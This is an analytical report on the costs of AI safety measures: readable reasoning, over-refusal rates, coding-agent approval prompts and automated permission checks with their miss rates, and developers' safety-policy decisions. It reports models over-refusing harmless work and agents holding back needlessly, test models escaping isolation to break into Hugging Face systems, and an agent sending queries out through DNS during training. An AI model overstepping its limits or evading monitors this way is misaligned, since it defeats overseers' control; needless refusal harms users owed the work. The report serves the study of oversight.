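Overseers can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't, but training only for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people or other models can read it. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek then rewarded the model for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer readable output, so its interest in a pleasant product also helped overseers.

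Developers often train models to reason in fewer tokens to save computing time and money, but this can make the reasoning harder to read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B this way. Another language model rated how complete and understandable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the answer recovered 56% of this loss but gave up about a fifth of the token savings.

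Suppose, for illustration, that compression cut the average chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 600. Giving up a fifth of the savings would bring it back to about 680, so the firm would pay for 13% more reasoning than with full compression. The tradeoff was worse on competition mathematics, where Anwar and colleagues recovered only 24% of the loss and gave up more than a quarter of the savings. A firm that sells millions of answers a day would notice costs of this size, but its customers might never look at the reasoning.

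Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can reduce its performance far more. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a model trained to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems got 60% right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In Kim and Lee's own version, the checkable model got 22% right and the other got 57%. They then had one model solve the problems and trained a second to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form, which kept accuracy at 57%.

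This almost eliminates the loss in accuracy but requires running a second model. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. An overseer who wants to know how the first model reached its answer would also still need the original chain of thought, since the second model might leave out the suspicious parts.

Keeping reasoning readable could mean giving up more performance or efficiency if models come to reason better without words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that reasoning in a model's internal numerical states allows more efficient parallel computation than writing it out one token at a time. This advantage has so far been hard to obtain in practice. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found that such reasoning did not reliably improve performance or efficiency when models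 moved to new tasks.

### Refusing harmless requests

Customers are more likely to notice a refusal than a few lost points on a mathematics test. Sun and colleagues' method nearly eliminated the loss in reasoning from safety training, but it substantially increased wrongful refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model they used wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones before the training and 48% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, and the model's average safety score fell from 99 to 96.

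Commercial models differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a protein from an organism or toxin with potential for misuse. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests involved harmless proteins, so the model that refused most often must have refused at least five-sixths of those.

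Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model told risky requests from harmless ones, and found that refusing more often did not mean a higher score. Grok 4.20 scored highest but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

Some of this may not be an alignment tax. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models fell into one category, and Weidener and colleagues think they reflect the company's access system more than the models. If a filter outside the model causes the refusals, they are part of the control tax, and the company could loosen the filter without retraining the model.

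Refusals can be especially disruptive for agents, because one refusal may stop a whole job. A hypothetical agent that wrongly refused 2% of steps would fail about 18% of its ten-step jobs. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models go ahead with an action at work or hold back. They wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and wrongly acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Almost half of the scenarios target needless caution, so models probably hold back wrongly less often in ordinary work. Still, a research firm whose agent keeps stopping has a good reason to try a competitor's, and the spread in refusal rates suggests that it would easily find a more permissive one.

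### A loss in months of progress

One way to judge how much a firm would gain by skipping safety training is to estimate how long ordinary progress takes to make up the benchmark points lost to that training. The number of points lost doesn't show this on its own.

The base model that Huang and colleagues used came out in September 2024, and s1.1 followed in February 2025. Average accuracy rose by 22.6 points in those five months, or about 4.5 points a month. At that pace, the 7.1 points lost to SafeChain equal 1.6 months of progress, and the 30.9 points lost to DirectRefusal equal 6.8 months.

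This conversion is rough because benchmark scores don't rise steadily. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME in about eight days of training. Scores also rose unusually fast in early 2025 because of the arrival of reasoning training, so the same loss would equal more months of progress in a slower period.

For agents, a more useful measure is the length of the tasks they can complete, which has been growing exponentially. If that length doubles every D months and a constraint reduces it by a share t, the constrained agent is behind by

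**D × log₂(1 / (1 − t)) months**

Suppose D is 4, which is close to the recent pace for software tasks. A 10% reduction then puts the agent about 18 days behind, a 30% reduction about two months, and a 50% reduction four months. The experiments above measured accuracy, not task length, so t can't be estimated from them.

A fixed percentage tax causes the same delay each year if progress is steady, and a shorter one if progress speeds up. A firm with a three-month lead could bear a 30% tax and still be ahead. Between two evenly matched firms, a delay of even 18 days might decide who wins a large contract. Progress doesn't automatically reduce every kind of tax. A more capable model can still refuse too often, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest.

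### Constraints on far more capable systems

Larger models don't seem to lose more capability from this kind of training than smaller ones do. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, it lost 1.3 points on MMLU, less than their 14-billion-parameter model did. Large models also did better in Bai and colleagues' early results.

But these experiments mostly taught models to refuse requests that people can easily recognize as harmful. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and suggested that the training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Developers of a system far more capable than themselves might want it to avoid plans whose dangers they don't understand, and they couldn't write ten examples of such plans.

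Requiring readability could also reduce such a system's performance much more. The 2024 experiment on checkable solutions used school mathematics, where a correct answer almost always has an explanation that people can follow. A system that designs new drugs or computer chips might find its best designs by reasoning that nobody can follow. A developer that allowed only designs that overseers could understand would have to give up the rest, and tests on today's models can't show how valuable those would be.

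## Approval prompts and automated checks on coding agents

Safety training burdens a developer mainly while it trains the model, but each approval prompt interrupts the person using a coding agent. Many users have found ways to avoid these interruptions. This is the best-documented case of people escaping a burdensome constraint on AI, although most of the records belong to the companies that sell the agents.

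### Ways around the prompts

Users of Claude Code who want fewer approval prompts can write an allow-rule, which approves every shell command that matches a pattern. (A shell command might start a test or delete a folder.) Users give up little control by allowing one code-formatting tool, but they give up nearly all of it by allowing Python, because the agent can write any program in Python and then run it. Users can also switch the prompts off altogether, which is called bypass mode.

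In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules seem to have been broad, like the rule for Python.

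These figures don't show how many of the bypass sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less dangerous. Sandboxes can remove most of the prompts without removing the protection. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The study, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up since the previous September, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been less patient with prompts from the start, so experience may explain only part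 of the difference.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. An interruption also can't undo a command that has already run.

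Approval prompts may burden skilled users more than novices. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. An expert who had to approve every action would therefore make more than twice as many decisions per instruction as a novice.

### How well people check

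Approving 97% of prompts isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, doesn't get tired, yet OpenAI says it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked through many prompts may also have been less careful to begin with.

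*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. The real figures may be worse, since few people like to admit that they approve requests without reading them.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

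But Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and should have refused seven. A programmer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one, and the prompt may not explain what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Such reports can't show how often review prevents damage, because people rarely report the cases where it does.

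Asking people to approve more actions can reduce safety if their attention runs out, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose the 80th of 100 commands in a session is dangerous. Going by Anthropic's testers, someone who has to approve every command would have about a 5% chance of stopping it. Suppose instead that a filter shows the person only ten commands, but wrongly approves one dangerous command in ten. If the person stops 17% of the dangerous commands they see, the chance of stopping this one is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%.

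Yan's results suggest that this benefit takes more than a few minutes to appear. When an automated filter cut the prompts from 18 to 10, participants blocked about 54% of the unwanted actions, no better than without the filter.

### The control tax

Yan's participants took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, a programmer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes answering them.

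The larger loss is probably the time the agent spends waiting for approval. Half of all Claude Code turns in the February study lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was often still at the keyboard. But the longest turns were quickly getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). If it had needed approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have done nothing until morning.

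Zhou's employer considered skipping permission prompts altogether too dangerous. Before Anthropic released its automated check, Zhou had started to build one in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. So at least one user responded to the control tax by trying to reduce it.

Anthropic reports that business-plan users of auto mode, its automated check, ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the whole difference, approval prompts had been reducing these firms' output by a fifth.

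But these users chose to turn the check on, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it accounted for that. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and found that early adopters of AI tools were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they adopted them. If the same kind of person adopted auto mode first, much of the 25% might be unrelated to prompts. The true figure could still be large for overnight work, where an agent waiting for approval would sit idle.

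### How the automated check works

The automated check's classifier does not examine most actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files within the project without this review, because users can normally undo such edits. The classifier examines actions that could do more harm, such as shell commands and web requests.

A first stage quickly answers yes or no to an action and errs on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for any refusal and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

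The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Switching to auto mode therefore adds control for a user who had approved all Python commands in advance.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for each stage:

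| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it lets through more than twice as many oversteps. Anthropic chose this more convenient check over a stricter one. OpenAI made a similar choice for its automated code reviewer, reasoning that people will bypass a slow or noisy defense. Researchers who study how to monitor models they distrust also have to weigh the harm a monitor prevents against the computing and human review it requires.

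The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had noticed it afterward, so the sample leaves out any overstep that everybody missed. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

### Is the check safer than people?

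In August, Anthropic reported that its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. For commands like these, human approval would therefore have added almost nothing to the check, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

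The main weakness of this comparison is that the testers were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. Someone who could lose a year of work might read the prompts more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in most of the real oversteps that the check missed in March, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

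Independent tests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had much less favorable results. When users hadn't fully stated what they allowed, the checks in three products approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

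The comparison covers only flagged sessions, which aren't typical, so it can be misleading. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 400 of the automated ones. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and ten automated ones would have involved serious harm. Serious harm would then be more common in auto mode, even though it occurred in a smaller percentage of that mode's flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

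The choice of mode can distort the comparison in the other direction. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but returns to manual approval when the agent has access to live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is more dangerous. The data also came only from customers who had allowed Anthropic to use it, and they may differ from other customers.

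So the automated check is probably better than a tired person at stopping obviously destructive commands. The evidence doesn't show that it is better than an attentive person who knows the project, or that people who switch to it will have fewer accidents overall.

Training can also provide some of the protection that a permission system does. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders tried to trick its newest models with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, and on average only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which runs without the check. Developers that train their models to resist such attacks also make it less risky to remove the prompts, at least for the kinds of attack they have tested.

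### What the extra output is worth

An agent that never waits for approval can write a lot more code, but a firm benefits only if the code turns into something useful. The company that He and colleagues studied set out in June 2025 to double its pull requests per engineer with AI, and had roughly done so by April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. They attribute an increase of about 50% to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so its cause is unclear.

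The typical pull request got bigger, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Spending on Claude Code grew from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, so even a modest benefit could justify it. But He and colleagues did not measure what the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

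Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect on software releases as well as on the writing of code. Using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

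They also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had increased but total use of new apps had not. The additional apps may be low quality, or customers may need more time to find them. The data leave out most software that firms write for their own use, where the results could be better.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In their model, code and human work are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If X is the amount of code, H the amount of human work, and the two count equally, finished output at one stage is

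**Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

All three start at 1 in this simplified version. If code rises by 180% and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%. A 25% rise in code, similar to the increase in pull requests that Anthropic reports, would raise output by about 10%. The g in the break-even rule would then be 10% instead of 25%.

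Approval prompts may therefore slow firms down less than the number of pull requests suggests. But once an agent no longer waits for approval, it often waits next for a code reviewer, which gives the firm a reason to loosen code review as well.

This seems to have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
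| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests and was reviewing most of them. The rate of reversals stayed steady, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it doesn't rule out flaws that take years to cause trouble.

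*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

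### Dropped, replaced or made cheaper

Before the automated check was introduced, a quarter of sessions began with no approval prompts, and many other users had approved so much in advance that the remaining prompts offered little protection. This supports the premise that constraints can be burdensome enough for people to abandon them.

Programmers turning off approval prompts is weaker evidence that competition made them do so. They may find the prompts annoying even if their employer has no serious rival. The programmer also has to click through the prompts, while the employer bears much of the loss if the agent deletes a database. At Nuro, engineers disliked the prompts, but the company didn't want to remove them. This principal-agent problem between a firm and its staff could loosen control without any pressure from other firms.

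The sellers responded by making control take less of users' time. Anthropic first made auto mode the default for only some subscribers, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan. With OpenAI's similar check, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than it does under manual approval. Both companies had a commercial reason to make this change, because customers get more work out of an agent that rarely stops. In this case, the change probably also made many users safer, since they had been approving nearly everything.

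Auto mode tightens control for users who previously ran in bypass mode, because it adds a check, and loosens it for users who read every command, because they get out of the habit of reading them. People can still choose manual approval for dangerous work, and some do. Vorwerck also describes engineers at two companies who set auto mode not to approve actions such as sending messages to other people. These users kept manual approval, which takes more effort, for the few actions where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

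Bypass mode is still available, and Anthropic left existing defaults in place unless users agreed to change them. It has not published the share of sessions that start in bypass mode since the change. If that share has fallen well below 25%, the less burdensome check has persuaded people who had been bypassing checks to accept one. If it hasn't, many users object even to a check that rarely interrupts them, and reducing the burden further may not persuade them.

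## How AI developers and their customers have acted

Programmers can turn off an approval prompt, but they have no say in whether a developer stops training a model that looks dangerous or sells it to an army. Developers have had to make several such decisions since 2025. They loosened some promises before rivals had forced them to. They also tightened some safeguards, at considerable cost, after something had gone wrong.

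It is hard to tell how much competition influenced these decisions. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without strong rivals, and the law, the political climate and the models were all changing at the same time. Companies also choose which reasons to publish. They would rather blame rivals for a dropped promise than admit that it was expensive, or explain a pause in training by citing responsibility instead of lawsuits.

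The public record probably also leaves out more loosening than tightening. Companies like to announce new safeguards, but a developer that cuts a round of testing from four weeks to two has no reason to tell anyone. Outsiders can find changes to a published safety policy by comparing versions, but they can't do this for a startup that never wrote one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous models, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

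The April 2025 version also covers the case where a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It may do so only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the shorter wording "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this wording had drawn criticism.

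A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with a cyberattack if anyone can already get that help from a rival's model. The incident may happen anyway, so *d*, the added chance of an incident in the break-even rule, is smaller.

The clause still allows safeguards to fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival releasing a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to just above 3 if it judged that doing so would hardly change the overall risk. If every other developer had the same clause, each could judge that its own added risk was small, and most of the industry could end up near 3.

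Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its considerations include the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have already released. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly each time this changes a decision.

The best explanation for the clause is that OpenAI expected competition. OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra, the first model it classed as Critical, and it tightened its safeguards in that case.

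Anthropic gave up more in February 2026. Earlier versions of its scaling policy specified the safeguards a model needed at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

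The two lists differ most for the most capable systems. For AI that could do the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the AI won't make even users backed by powerful states much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Taking these steps would not guarantee that a company could make the recommended argument.

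Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

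In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to rivals. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards. For example, the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

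Rivalry was probably the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise about future models, but the company was acting on a forecast. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". No customer had yet punished it for keeping the promise. It also kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it had introduced "at reasonable costs". Its decision fits the racing models, in which firms cut safety because of what they expect their rivals to do.

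The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. An appendix lists commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

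OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix have opposite defaults. OpenAI stays strict until it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic takes on the stricter commitments only once it is confident that its rivals are careful. Developers often can't tell how good each other's safeguards are, and OpenAI's stricter standard then stays in place while Anthropic's stricter commitments don't take effect.

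### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to loosen two limits on the US military's use of its models, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

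On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard but said the agreement included protections against the same two uses. xAI had already agreed to the standard for classified work.

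The refusal could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract. When it sued the government in March, its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, although a company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to give a high estimate. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked those actions later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

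Anthropic also gained some customers. Its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days of the refusal. Few of the people who downloaded it could have been affected by the disputed terms, so they seem to have rewarded the company simply for having limits. But a subscriber is worth much less than a military contract, and this enthusiasm may fade quickly.

This is the clearest case of a rival quickly taking business that a developer lost by keeping a constraint. It supports the premise that competition puts firms that keep constraints at a disadvantage, but under ordinary competition Anthropic would have lost only the contract. Most of the threatened loss arose because the customer could also use the powers of the state against the company. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, which is hard to explain by rivalry or short-term profit.

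### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have Critical cyber capability. For such a model, the 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

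OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped and added that summer. The table also includes a second pause in September.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or added | Time or computing power |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Restarted one by one, some only after changes |
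| By mid-August | Stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned training run | At least ten days |
| From August | Added monitoring of training and tests in which capable models use tools | About 20% of the computing power being monitored |
| September 20 to October 1 | Stopped training and testing its most capable models | 11 days |

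OpenAI paused parts of AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). The company wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused only some of the work, although the framework's word "halt" had suggested a more complete stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still on hold in mid-August, while others had met the new security requirements and continued. This first real test of the rule also led OpenAI to say it would rewrite the framework.

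An incident and a rule OpenAI had already written explain the August pause better than rivalry does. It is unclear which mattered more. OpenAI named both as reasons for urgency, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. If so, the rule worked at least briefly, although Anthropic had given up the same kind of commitment six months earlier as unworkable for a single company.

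The delay was large enough to matter in a close race. If the two pauses had held up all of OpenAI's progress, it would have lost 25 days. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, losing 25 days is equivalent to a constraint that shortens those tasks by about 13%. The actual delay could have been shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because the largest run waited and many smaller jobs had to move to new systems.

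Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. If it adds 20% to the computing power a job needs, a fixed supply can do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of the job as before. The 20% figure is higher than the 10% tax that worried Leike, but he was thinking of customers who compare products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research, where customers wouldn't notice it directly.

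Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might make such a pause necessary. Both companies were slowing the release of some models, and all the leading developers had signed a letter about "pacing" the frontier, but neither company was stopping. So the pause didn't produce the matching slowdown that some models of AI races predict, though it may have been too short for a rival to change its plans.

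Customers were more likely to notice the safeguards on Astra itself. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It warned that safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work not directly related to cybersecurity. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

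OpenAI accepted this friction at launch. As with approval prompts on coding agents, the company kept the checks but said it would adjust them to interrupt people less.

### Training without the internet

The September pause began with a much smaller escape, described in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person started to look into it three minutes later. It still took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

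OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and added blocks at two independent layers. On September 28, before the pause ended, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October it said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

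OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the new arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would not have saved all of the two and a half hours in September, because people also have to decide to give the order.

It is harder to estimate what a developer loses by training offline than what it loses from a pause. A developer can replace the live web with stored pages, but a model that practices only on stored pages might be worse at finding current information. If the difference is small, a rival would gain little by dropping the ban.

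The ban ends when training ends. OpenAI's employees try out new models before release, and at that stage the models can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI is strictest during research because the models haven't finished their safety training and may work in very large groups. It once had 10,000 agents work on a mathematics problem. Being strictest at this stage probably also makes commercial sense, because no customer is waiting for an agent in training to finish a job.

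An incident is the best explanation for this change as well. Rivalry shows up mainly in what OpenAI asked of others. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that AI labs may need to slow development, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked for collective action by the labs and for "government interventions that shift incentives". A firm that has just accepted expensive safeguards gains if its rivals have to accept them too, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out about firms in a race. OpenAI may also sincerely believe the rules are needed, and it could make the same requests for either reason.

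### Lawsuits, investigations and insurance

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to test its models with reduced safeguards, so the damage it suffered was an externality. Lawsuits and fines can make a developer bear more of such losses, which raises *s* in the break-even rule.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The pauses had ended before the suit was filed, so it can't have caused them, although OpenAI may well have expected to be sued. If the state wins, other developers will have a better idea of what a similar failure would cost them.

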